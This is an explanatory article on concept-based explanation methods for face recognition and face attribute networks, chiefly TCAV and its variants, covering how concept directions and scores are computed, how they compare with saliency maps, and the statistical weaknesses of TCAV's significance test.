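# Concept-based explanations and what they show about face networks

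## What is a face network, and what is a concept?

Concept-based explanations describe how a neural network works in terms of properties people can name, such as "beard", "smiling" or "eyeglasses". They belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of trained networks understandable. The better-known approach in that field is pixel attribution, which gives each pixel or region of an image a weight and usually shows the weights as a heat map. In *Explaining Deep Face Algorithms through Visualization*, John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2023) survey both approaches and describe concept-based methods as attempts to align a network's internal features with human concepts.

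A face network is a neural network that takes a picture of a face as input. Some face networks estimate age, expression or the angle of the head, and others help decide whether two pictures show the same person. Car-rental firms use them against identity fraud, and safety systems use them to check where a driver's head is pointing. John and colleagues note that faces, unlike the objects in ordinary photographs, all share one layout, and that the differences relevant to a task are often slight.

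### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network is a series of calculation steps called layers. The first layer works on the pixel values, each later layer works on the numbers from the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output. The numbers that a layer produces for one image are its activations. A layer that divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and computes 512 numbers for each cell has 25,088 activations. We can treat activations as coordinates, so a layer with two activations places each image at a point on a plane, and a layer with 25,088 places it at a point in a space with that many dimensions.

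Take a toy network with a layer of only three activations, *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, and a single output, a score for "smiling":

score = 2*a*₁ − *a*₂ + 0*a*₃

A photograph that produces the activations 3, 1 and 4 gets a score of 5. Researchers call such a raw output score a logit. For a yes-or-no label, a fixed formula converts the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 5 means about 99%.

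The gradient is the list of rates at which the logit changes as each activation changes. Here it is (2, −1, 0). Raising the first activation by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.2, raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1, and changing the third has no effect. Real networks are not weighted sums, so their gradients differ from image to image and are accurate only for small changes in the activations.

A layer can hold information that does not affect a given output. Suppose the third activation is high whenever the person in the picture wears glasses. Someone could use that number to tell who wears glasses, but changing it would not change the smiling score.

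### Two kinds of face network

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face algorithms, separates recognition from analysis. NIST scientist Patrick Grother says recognition concerns who is in an image, while analysis concerns "what about an image" (Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*). Networks for the two tasks have different outputs, which affects what there is to explain.

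An attribute classifier is a face analysis network. It is trained on images with labels such as "aged 30 to 39" or "smiling", and it outputs one logit for each label. An explanation of its behaviour can start from a single image and a single logit.

A face recognition network has to work for people who were never in its training data, so it cannot have an output for each person. It produces a template instead: a vector, often of 512 numbers, that stands for the face. (Many papers call it an embedding.) By design, none of the 512 numbers stands for a nose or an age, and a template is of little use until a system compares it with another one. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two templates *z*₁ and *z*₂ and ignores their lengths:

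cosine similarity = (*z*₁ · *z*₂) / (‖*z*₁‖ ‖*z*₂‖)

The cosine similarity of two templates is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If it exceeds a threshold, the system declares a match. The system therefore decides identity by comparing two pictures, and the network has no logit for "same person".

In practice, networks place pictures of the same person much closer together than pictures of different people. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) measured cosine distances for several networks on a standard test collection. For one 50-layer network, the average distance was 0.290 between pictures of the same person and 0.996 between pictures of different people. If distance is one minus similarity, as is usual, those averages correspond to similarities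 of about 0.71 and almost zero.

### Training on identity labels

The wide separation in that comparison comes from how the networks were trained. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) introduced one widely used method. During training, the network has an extra final layer that holds one vector for each person in the training data, and this vector acts as a centre for that person's pictures. The largest single dataset in most of the paper's experiments had 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people, and so about 85,000 centres. For every picture, the training procedure measures the angle between the picture's template and each centre, then adjusts the network to move the template towards that person's centre and away from the others.

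The margin is meant to make this task harder. ArcFace adds 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, to the angle between a template and the correct centre before it computes the score, so a template 30 degrees away counts as if it were 59 degrees away. To score well despite this, the network has to pack each person's templates tightly together and leave gaps between different people's templates. After training, engineers discard the layer of centres and keep only the part that produces templates.

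AdaFace, a later method (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022), varies the margin with image quality. It addresses the problem that some training pictures are too degraded for anyone to identify the person. A network trained to fit them will use whatever else lowers its training error, such as clothing colour or image resolution. AdaFace therefore gives hard examples more weight when image quality is high and less when it is low. It estimates quality from the length of the template before scaling. This estimate is rough, and its correlation with a standard quality score was 0.52 in a sample of 1,534 training images.

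Both methods use only the person's identity as a label. Glasses, beards and age are not labelled, so any information about them in a template is a by-product of training. Leroy and colleagues point out that a network can perform well without removing properties that change between pictures of the same person, such as eyeglasses. Each person's pictures only need to land in the right region of the space, and within that region they may still be arranged by glasses or lighting. How much of this information a given network keeps has to be measured.

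### Errors and thresholds

A face recognition system can make two kinds of error, and how often it makes each depends on the threshold. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs it wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs it wrongly rejects.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs. At a threshold of 0.30, the system rejects 4 same-person pairs and accepts 100 different-person pairs, so the false non-match rate is 0.4% and the false match rate is 0.1%. Raising the threshold to 0.40 makes it reject 12 same-person pairs and accept 10 different-person pairs, which triples the false non-match rate to 1.2% and cuts the false match rate to 0.01%. Grother describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to implement a policy, and a bank may well choose a different one from a photo-sorting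 service.

Published figures take much the same form. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) set each algorithm's threshold so that it falsely matched 1 in 10,000 different-person pairs of police photographs. Five accurate algorithms then rejected about 2 in 1,000 same-person pairs. Current tests can be much stricter about false matches. The trade publication Biometric Update reported in March 2026, in *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, that an algorithm somewhat above the middle of NIST's field had a false non-match rate of 1.08% at a false match rate of one in a million.

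Such rates are averages over a population of pairs, so they can hide very high error rates for particular kinds of pairs. At the threshold that gave 1 false match in 10,000 overall, the five algorithms that Hanaoka and colleagues highlighted falsely matched identical twins more than 99% of the time. A match means that two templates are close, most commonly but not always because they come from the same person.

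### Image collections

Researchers train and test face networks on a small number of shared collections. Four of them come up repeatedly in work on concepts:

- **CelebA** contains pictures of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels each, among them "eyeglasses", "smiling" and "male", though some of the labels are loosely defined.
- **LFW** (Labeled Faces in the Wild) is a test collection of 13,233 images of 5,749 people, and is the one on which Leroy and colleagues measured their distances.
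- **VGGFace2** has 3.3 million images of about 9,100 people, and researchers use it mostly for training.
- **Glint360K** is a much larger training collection, with roughly 17 million images of about 360,000 people.

### Concepts and where concept explanations came from

In this field, a concept is a property that a person can name or recognise. A researcher can define one for a method with a concept set, which contains example images that show the property and counterexamples that don't. For eyeglasses, the set might be 100 faces with glasses and 100 without, which is easy to assemble from CelebA's labels. Some methods instead look for recurring patterns in the activations, which people then try to name.

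The current line of work began in 2017 with the study of single units, the individual feature detectors inside a layer. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored how well each unit's activity lined up with labelled objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. They wanted to know whether single units correspond to recognisable things better than random mixtures of units do. If not, a unit that seems to detect lamps would be no more meaningful than a random mixture. The longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than one would expect from random mixtures.

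That result concerns what a network contains, but a unit may respond to stripes without stripes affecting whether the network classifies an image as a zebra. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues objected that existing explanations relied on input features such as pixels, while people think in other terms. To estimate a concept's effect on the output, they developed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which they presented at a conference in 2018. TCAV represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations and uses gradients to estimate how sensitive a class's score is to movement along that direction.

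A user can define a concept by examples even if the network has no label for it, and the examples need not come from the network's training data. In some of the TCAV experiments, 30 images from a search engine were enough. But the method receives only the images, not the concept's name. If everyone with glasses in the concept set is also an older man, nothing in the set separates glasses from age or sex, and the concept that the researcher calls "eyeglasses" is a mixture of all three.

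### Encoding, using and explaining

The claim that a face recognition network "knows about" eyeglasses could mean that the network encodes them, that it uses them, or that they explain one of its decisions, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A network encodes eyeglasses if their presence can be read from its activations. The standard test is a probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations instead of pictures. The researcher might compute templates for 1,000 faces, half of them with glasses, then train the probe on some templates and test it on the rest. No one should appear in both sets, because the probe could then succeed by recognising people who always wear glasses. If the probe is right 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, the templates encode eyeglasses. A failure is weaker evidence, because the information could be there in a form too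 complicated for a simple classifier.

A network uses eyeglasses if changing only the eyeglasses changes its output. Showing this requires an intervention, such as editing glasses into a photograph or shifting the activations directly. The toy network above encoded eyeglasses in its third activation but did not use them for its smiling score. The difference between encoding and using eyeglasses is smaller at the template, because every number in a template enters the cosine, but it still exists. Older people wear glasses more often, so a probe might do well above chance from traces of age alone, and adding glasses to a picture might then hardly change the template. Changing only the eyeglasses is also difficult in practice. An edit that adds thick frames may cover the eyebrows as well, and the change in output would then be partly due to the eyebrows.

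Suppose two photographs of one woman have a similarity of 0.70, and editing glasses into one of them lowers it to 0.62. This shows that the network uses eyeglasses when it computes similarity. But if the threshold for a match is 0.40, the photographs match with or without the glasses, so the glasses don't explain the decision.

The third claim concerns a particular decision of this kind. For example, a system might reject a man who enrolled without glasses but now wears heavy frames, because his similarity score is only 0.37. Editing out the frames and changing nothing else raises the score to 0.48. The glasses explain the rejection in the sense that he would have passed without them. They need not be the only explanation, since better lighting might also have let him pass.

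Glasses could also cause the opposite error, a match between two strangers wearing similar frames. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity. It says eyeglasses or reflections can in principle cause them too, but that such effects are specific to particular algorithms, so finding one in a given network is poor evidence about other networks.

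## What can a concept explanation say that a pixel map cannot?

Suppose a network gives a photograph a high score for "smiling" and someone wants to know why. A pixel attribution method produces a heat map with a bright patch over the mouth, while a concept method produces a number for a property the user has named, such as "visible teeth". Supporters of concept methods argue that this number can carry information the heat map leaves out.

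### How a gradient saliency map works

The simplest saliency map uses gradients with respect to the pixels of the image instead of a layer's activations. For a class *k* with logit *h*ₖ and an image *x*, the weight of the pixel at position (*a*, *b*) is

weight(*a*, *b*) = ∂*h*ₖ(*x*) / ∂*x*ₐ,ᵦ

If brightening a pixel at the corner of the mouth by 0.01 raises the "smiling" logit by 0.002, that pixel has a weight of 0.2. One backward pass through the network gives every pixel's weight, and the software then colours the pixels with the largest weights.

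Raw gradients tend to be noisy, and they describe only the effect of very small changes. When a network's smile score is already near its maximum, a slight change to the mouth may hardly move it, even though the mouth is the reason for the score. Integrated Gradients addresses this by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM works on the coarse grid of a late layer, so it highlights regions instead of single pixels. Occlusion, which needs no gradients, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls.

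### What concepts add

All of these maps mark a place without identifying which property there matters. This is a particular problem for faces. Plesh, Križaj and colleagues note in *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* that saliency maps for face recognition generally highlight the eyes, nose and mouth without showing what about them distinguishes one person from another. They add that the maps vary a great deal, which makes it easy to pick out the ones that suit a theory. For an attribute classifier, a highlighted mouth could mean that the network responds to lip shape, a smile or lipstick. These concepts occupy the same pixels, but the difference matters because a gender classifier that relies on lipstick will make mistakes that one relying on lip shape will not.

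Some limitations of pixel maps come from particular methods. When John and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to networks for three different face tasks, it mostly highlighted the centre of the face, whatever the identity, expression or pose. On a picture with smiling lips and crying eyes, Grad-CAM failed to pick out the relevant part for each emotion, while occlusion did better. A good map can therefore show whether a network is responding to the mouth or the eyes, but even a perfect map could not show whether it is responding to a smile or to lipstick.

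Kim and colleagues also objected that a saliency map describes a single picture. If the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, someone has to look through many maps to decide how much ears matter for cats in general. A TCAV score covers a whole class. This advantage is smaller for faces, because their common layout lets researchers line the maps up. John and colleagues describe a method that projects each map onto a neutral frontal face and combines the results into one map for the whole network. They use maps of this kind to examine a gender classifier that labelled a woman without makeup as male, and find that it relied on the eyes. It remains unclear whether the classifier responded to eye makeup, the eyebrows or the shape of the eyes.

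Concept-based explanations also let users choose what to test for. A researcher who suspects that a gender classifier uses lipstick can collect faces with and without lipstick and test whether the classifier relies on it. A pixel map doesn't let the researcher test for lipstick specifically.

Finally, some properties have no single location. Age shows in skin, hair and the shape of the face, and John and colleagues warn that there may be no direct mapping between wrinkles and age. A saliency map assigns importance to pixels, so it can only show age as separate regions. A concept set of older and younger faces represents age as one property, but it does not reveal which visible signs of age the network picked up.

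### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues tested their method against saliency maps in a setting where they could estimate the right answer. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one, so that a picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. They trained four networks, each on a version of the dataset with a different amount of caption noise. Without noise, the caption always named the class. At 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of having a random word, such as "rabbit", as its caption.

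A network trained on such pictures can learn to recognise the object, the caption or both. To estimate which mattered more, the researchers tested each network on pictures without captions. They took high accuracy as evidence that the network used the object, and a drop in accuracy as evidence that it had depended on the caption. This gives only an approximate ground truth, because a network that can recognise the object without a caption might still use the caption when there is one.

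By this measure, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption when they classified cabs. For cucumbers, the balance shifted towards the object as the captions became noisier. TCAV scores for the "object" and "caption" concepts closely matched both patterns.

The researchers then asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to read saliency maps of the same networks. Each person worked with one of two networks, trained with either 0% or 100% caption noise. They did six tasks covering the three classes and two kinds of map, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task they saw four pictures with their maps, rated the importance of the object and of the caption on ten-point scales, and said how confident they were.

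People using the maps identified the more important concept 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be highly confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two kinds of map led people to the right concept, the other did not.

This is good evidence that people misread these maps, but it does not show that people understand TCAV better, because no participant saw a TCAV score. The researchers compared the scores with the ground truth themselves, while participants had to interpret the maps. A fair comparison would have given a second group the TCAV scores and asked the same questions. Those readers might also have made mistakes.

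### What pixel maps do better

Defenders of pixel methods can reply that a map, unlike a TCAV score, explains a single decision and shows where the evidence lies. A woman whom a classifier has labelled as male wants to know why her own photograph got that label, and a score for the whole class may not explain it. A map could also reveal that a high score for "lipstick" came from the network responding to long hair, which often appears in the same pictures.

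Users also don't need a hypothesis before they look at a pixel map. One well-known classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow or grass behind them. A concept test would have exposed this only if someone had thought to test for snow, but a pixel map that highlights the background can lead a user to suspect it.

### Methods that locate concepts in an image

Several methods now combine the two kinds of explanation. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) builds on an older pixel method, layer-wise relevance propagation. The older method sends the output score backwards through the network as relevance, layer by layer, and each unit passes on exactly as much as it received. The relevance that reaches the pixels forms the heat map.

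Concept Relevance Propagation adds a filter that keeps the relevance flowing through one channel of a chosen layer and sets the rest to zero. A channel is a feature detector that the layer applies at every position. Suppose a "smiling" logit of 5 sends 3 units of relevance through a channel for raised mouth corners and 1 through a channel for visible teeth. Filtering for each channel in turn gives two maps over the mouth, with totals of 3 and 1. For simplicity, the method can treat every channel as one concept, but if a channel responds to both teeth and lipstick, its map will mix them.

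Visual-TCAV starts from a concept that the user defines by examples. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, compute the average activations for images with the concept and for images without it, and take the difference as the concept's direction. They then average this direction over all positions, which leaves one weight *p*ᵢ for each channel *i*. In a new image, the strength of the concept at each position is

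*M* = max(0, Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *F*ᵢ)

where *F*ᵢ is the activation of channel *i* at that position. With just two channels and weights of 3 and −1 for "lipstick", a position on the mouth with activations 2 and 1 gets a value of 5. A position on the forehead with activations 0 and 2 would get −2, which becomes 0. After scaling, these values form a map of where the network recognises the concept.

The map does not depend on any class, so it shows only that the network encodes lipstick at the mouth. To estimate how much the concept contributes to a class, De Santis and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to the layer's activations. They count the contributions from channels with a high concept weight and from positions where the concept map is bright. Concepts such as mouth, smile and lipstick can therefore have nearly the same map but very different contributions.

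They tried this on a gender classifier trained on CelebA and found that "lipstick" and "beard" both contributed significantly to its predictions. In another network, which misclassified an ox as a dalmatian, "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. The contributions of different concepts may overlap, so adding them together doesn't fully explain a decision.

De Santis and colleagues also ran a variant of the caption experiment. They put a letter in a coloured square at a random place in some of the training pictures, for example a "T" for taxis, and trained five networks with between 0% and 100% of the pictures tagged. They then tested the networks on pictures that all had the wrong tag. This is a harder test than leaving the captions out, because the tag conflicts with the rest of the picture.

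As the share of tagged training pictures rose, accuracy on the wrongly tagged pictures fell, so the tags were gaining influence. The contributions from Visual-TCAV followed this change. TCAV scores stayed high for both the objects and the tags in every network trained with tags, because TCAV measures how often a concept raises the logit, not by how much. This second experiment qualifies the good result that Kim and colleagues obtained, since the TCAV scores showed that both concepts mattered but not which mattered more.

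A more recent method, *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), removes the need to collect examples. A language model proposes concepts for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model finds them in the pictures. *ConEx* weights each concept by how much blanking out its region lowers the class probability. This works for a beak, but blanking out the mouth on a face removes both the smile and the lipstick, so the weight could not separate their effects.

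Elisha and colleagues asked 58 people to match a concept highlighted in a picture to one of five candidates. They chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% for two earlier concept methods. The task measures whether people can recognise the concepts, which is easier than predicting what the network will do with them.

### Do explanations help people predict a network?

A stricter test is whether people who have seen explanations can predict the network's output on new images. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used this test with 1,150 people and six pixel attribution methods. Participants studied five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, a heat map for each. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without maps, and repeated the procedure twice. The researchers divided each group's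 accuracy by that of people who had trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

The maps helped in two of three tasks. For the network that told huskies from wolves by the background, Grad-CAM scored 1.34. After the last session, people shown its maps correctly predicted 84% of the network's answers, compared with 63% for people without explanations. On two families of leaves that laypeople find hard to tell apart, the best methods scored 1.13. No method helped on kit foxes and red foxes, where the network was wrong about half of the images shown.

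Colin and colleagues looked for a reason and found that the maps helped less when the highlighted regions looked more alike in the two classes. Standard measures of how faithfully a map reflects the network did not predict whether people found it useful. For example, knowing that a network uses a fox's ears is of little help when the two kinds of fox differ in the shape of their ears. Faces all have the same parts in the same places, so by this reasoning pixel maps should be of little help with them too.

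The evidence that concepts fill this gap is mixed. Colin and colleagues cite an earlier study with synthetic images in which concept-based explanations did not help people find the features that biased a network. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same prediction test to concept explanations, with 465 participants and with otters and beavers in place of the leaves. It compared two established concept-discovery methods, ACE and CRAFT, with a new one, also called VisionLogic. The new method looks for an image region that switches off one of the network's important features when blurred, and shows people such regions across many images.

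| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Control saliency map | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

ACE and CRAFT were about as useful as no explanation, or slightly worse. VisionLogic helped with huskies and wolves, where it beat every other condition by a statistically significant margin. It did not help with the foxes, the task on which pixel maps had failed. We can't rank VisionLogic's 1.25 against Grad-CAM's 1.34, because the two studies used different participants and adapted the image sets, and Geng and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM.

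People can also have both kinds of explanation at once. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of concepts and then derive the class from them, so a user can change a concept and see how that affects the class. Participants changed concepts less often when they also had saliency maps. The paper suggests that the maps gave them enough insight into the model. But participants also reported giving the model's predictions little weight, so some may have been less interested in testing it.

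## How does TCAV derive a concept direction and test it?

To run TCAV, a researcher needs a trained network, one of its output classes, and example images of a concept. TCAV returns the fraction of the class's images for which a small step towards the concept would raise the class's logit. It does not change the network. Kim and colleagues designed the method for users with little or no knowledge of machine learning, and most of the user's work is collecting images.

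### The concept set and the layer

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a "smiling" classifier responds to visible teeth. She collects 100 pictures of faces that show teeth and 100 counterexamples. In the standard procedure, the counterexamples are random images, so a few may also show teeth.

When the concept is a facial feature such as teeth, the random images should also be faces. If they showed streets and furniture, a classifier could separate them from the concept images by checking for a face, and the resulting direction would have little to do with teeth.

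Concept images are usually scarce. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) note that a typical concept in one widely used labelled collection has about 50 examples, while random images are almost unlimited. In *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on TCAV, Li recommends more than 50 images in each set, and even more for abstract concepts such as "happiness".

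The researcher also has to choose a layer, because a concept direction exists only in the activation space of a particular layer. Kim and colleagues join all of a layer's activations into one long vector. This preserves position, so teeth in the middle of the picture produce a different vector from teeth in a corner. Other researchers first average the activations over all positions, as *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) does for networks that detect skin cancer. In a layer with 25,088 activations on a 7 by 7 grid, averaging would leave 512 values.

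### From a classifier to a direction

The next step is to run all 200 pictures through the network, record their activations at the chosen layer and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. A linear classifier gives each activation a weight, adds up the weighted activations and adds a constant. If *f*(*x*) stands for the activations of image *x*, the classifier assigns the image to the concept when

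*w* · *f*(*x*) + *c* > 0

The images for which this sum is exactly zero lie on the boundary. With two activations the boundary is a line, with three it is a plane, and with more it is the equivalent flat surface, called a hyperplane. The weight vector *w* is perpendicular to the boundary, and mathematicians call such a vector a normal. Moving an image's activations parallel to the boundary leaves the classifier's sum unchanged, while moving them along *w* raises it as fast as possible. The concept activation vector (CAV) is this normal, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards the concept images:

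*v* = *w* / ‖*w*‖

Suppose a layer has only two activations, *a* and *b*, and training gives the weights (3, 4) and the constant −5. A picture with activations (1, 1) gets 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, so the classifier puts it on the "visible teeth" side. A picture with activations (0.5, 0.5) gets −1.5 and falls on the other side. Dividing the weights by their length, 5, gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8).

The released TCAV code trains a linear support vector machine as its classifier by default, which looks for a boundary with a wide gap on both sides. Logistic regression is a common alternative. Visual-TCAV, by De Santis and colleagues, instead uses the difference between the two sets' average activations, which requires no training. These three methods can give different directions from the same pictures.

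A CAV always exists, even for a meaningless concept. A linear classifier with 25,088 weights can separate 200 pictures into almost any two groups, including random ones. Perfect accuracy on the training pictures is therefore not evidence that the layer encodes the concept, so researchers also test the classifier on pictures it wasn't trained on. High accuracy on those pictures is evidence that the layer encodes whatever distinguishes the two sets. According to *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026), the classifier's accuracy shows whether the network encodes a concept, and the sensitivity calculation that follows shows whether the network uses it.

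Kim and colleagues also checked their CAVs by eye. They took pictures that had not been used to train a CAV and ranked them by the cosine similarity between each picture's activations and the CAV. The top three pictures of stripes ranked by a "CEO" CAV were pinstripes, and the top three pictures of neckties ranked by a "model women" CAV all showed women wearing neckties. They suggest using such rankings to reveal biases in the example images. In a second check, they changed a random image step by step to activate a CAV as strongly as possible, then compared the resulting pattern with the intended concept.

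### Conceptual sensitivity and the TCAV score

With a direction in hand, the researcher can measure how the class's logit responds to it. Let *h*ₖ be the part of the network after the chosen layer, which turns activations into the logit for class *k*. The conceptual sensitivity for image *x* is the rate at which that logit changes as the activations move along the CAV:

*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*h*ₖ(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*ₖ(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*ₖ(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

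The expression on the right is the dot product of the logit's gradient and the CAV. Computing it takes one backward pass through the later layers. Li points out that its sign depends only on the angle between the gradient and the CAV. The sensitivity is positive when that angle is below 90 degrees and negative when it is above.

The TCAV score summarises these sensitivities over *X*ₖ, the set of images labelled as class *k*:

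TCAV score = (number of images in *X*ₖ with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of images in *X*ₖ)

A score near 1 means a small step towards the concept raises the logit for almost every image of the class, and a score near 0 means it does so for almost none. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent direction of influence.

### A worked example

Suppose the "smiling" logit depends on the two activations as follows:

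*h* = 2*a* − *b*²

Its gradient is (2, −2*b*). With the CAV (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is

*S* = 2 × 0.6 − 2*b* × 0.8 = 1.2 − 1.6*b*

The value of *a* has dropped out, so only *b* matters. Four pictures of smiling people give these results:

| Picture | *b* | *S* | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.88 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.0 | −0.40 | No |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Picture 3 adds as much to the score as Picture 1, although its sensitivity is only one-eleventh as large. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could account for the size of the sensitivities, but they chose the share of positive ones because it is easy to interpret.

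Picture 3's positive sensitivity is also fragile. It describes the effect of an extremely small step along the CAV. Because the logit curves, a step of length 0.2 would lower the logit by about 0.01. Turning the CAV by two degrees, to about (0.57, 0.82), would also make the sensitivity slightly negative and drop the score from 0.75 to 0.50.

CAVs vary from run to run because each run uses different random images. Wenkmann and Garreau show that using ten times as many random images cuts a CAV's variance to about a tenth. In their experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score soon stopped falling. They explain that pictures with values close to zero, like Picture 3, keep switching between positive and negative however little the CAV varies.

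### Why the score is 0 or 1 before a linear last layer

In many networks the last step before the logits is a plain weighted sum. If a researcher applies TCAV to the activations that enter this step, the logit is

*h*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *f*(*x*) + *b*ₖ

where *w*ₖ holds the network's own weights for the class. The gradient is then *w*ₖ for every image, so the sensitivity *w*ₖ · *v* is also the same for every image. Either all of them count as positive or none do. If the "smiling" logit were 2*a* − *b* instead of 2*a* − *b*², the sensitivity would be 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 for any picture, and the score would be 1.

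In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) state this as a theorem and note that it applies to the pooled activations just before the output in common designs such as ResNet, Inception and DenseNet. They use it to save computing time by replacing a backward pass for every image with a single multiplication of two vectors. The theorem also means that a published score of 1 at this layer can reflect a tiny effect. An average of 0.7 over many reruns means that 70% of the CAVs gave a score of 1 and the rest gave 0, so it reflects agreement between CAVs, not the share of images that respond to the concept.

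### The significance test

Random images also produce a CAV, so a TCAV score could be an accident of which images were used. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with the same concept images and a new set of random images each time. Each run produces a new CAV and a new TCAV score, and the scores should be similar if the concept matters to the class.

They then apply a two-sided *t*-test to see whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. For *n* runs with average score *T* and standard deviation *s*, the test statistic is

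*t* = (*T* − 0.5) / (*s* / √*n*)

The farther *t* is from 0, the smaller the *p*-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the true average were 0.5.

Symmetry justifies the choice of 0.5. Suppose a researcher trains a CAV to separate one random set from another. Swapping the two sets reverses the CAV, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.2. Both orders are equally likely, so the scores average 0.5 over many random pairs. This argument assumes that no sensitivity is exactly zero. Zeros count as "not positive" whichever way the CAV points, so they pull the average below 0.5.

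Finally, Kim and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses to limit false positives from repeated testing. They divide by two, which lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.025. This correction is mild for a large study, because testing ten concepts at nine layers takes 90 tests, and about two of them would succeed by chance even if no concept mattered. Li describes a stricter version that divides by the number of concepts.

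The test filters out directions whose effect depends on which random images were in the set. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the score was not consistent across reruns, so the test removed it. "Striped" was the most important concept for zebras in all the results that passed.

A concept can still pass the test when its CAV partly represents something else. Aslam and colleagues report that about 99.35% of the blond people in CelebA do not wear a necktie. A "necktie" concept set built from CelebA will therefore contain hardly any blond hair, so the CAV may partly represent hair colour. The test cannot detect this mixture because all 500 runs use the same necktie pictures, so all 500 CAVs can contain it and give consistent scores.

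A significant result also gives little information about the size of an effect. Suppose the average score is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.10. With 10 runs, *t* is 0.63 and *p* is about 0.54, so the result is not significant. With 500 runs, *t* is 4.5 and *p* is about 0.00001. The average score is the same negligible distance from 0.5 in both cases. Wenkmann and Garreau's analysis shows that the variance of the average score is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so with enough runs almost any departure from 0.5 becomes significant.

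Reruns with a fixed concept set can even make a random concept look meaningful. If someone picks 30 pictures at random as a concept, their average activations will differ slightly from those of other pictures. Every run uses the same 30 pictures, so this accidental difference recurs and can push the scores consistently to one side of 0.5. The *t*-test assumes the runs are independent, so this consistency can make the result statistically significant.

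This worry has some experimental support. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports that TCAV's *t*-test had a false positive rate of 100% on the concepts it considered, and argues that this happened because the test underestimates how much scores vary when there is no real concept. The paper proposes a permutation test instead, which repeatedly shuffles the labels "concept" and "not concept" among the pictures and compares the real result with the shuffled ones. Its false positive rate on the same concepts was 0%. Both figures come from a small set of concepts in a paper promoting the alternative, so they are better evidence that the *t*-test can fail than of how often it does.

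### The test in the released code

The code that Kim and colleagues released differs from their paper in ways that can change a result. Its plotting function, `plot_results()`, compares the concept's scores with scores from random concepts instead of with 0.5. A random concept uses a random set of pictures in place of the concept images.

| | Paper | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the gradient | The class's logit | A loss that involves all classes |
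| Comparison | The fixed value 0.5 | Scores of random concepts |
| Threshold | 0.05 divided by 2, at the usual level | 0.05 |
| Number of runs | Typically 500 | The user's choice |

The comparison with random concepts is harder to pass when random scores vary widely. Suppose 10 runs with a real concept average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, while 10 runs with random concepts average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The paper's test gives a *t* of 3.2 and a *p* of about 0.01, which is significant even after the correction. The code's test accounts for the spread of both groups, so *t* falls to about 1.2 and *p* rises to about 0.26. With 500 runs of each kind, the difference would be significant in both tests, so the random comparison doesn't remove the problem of tiny effects. It does help when random concepts do not average exactly 0.5.

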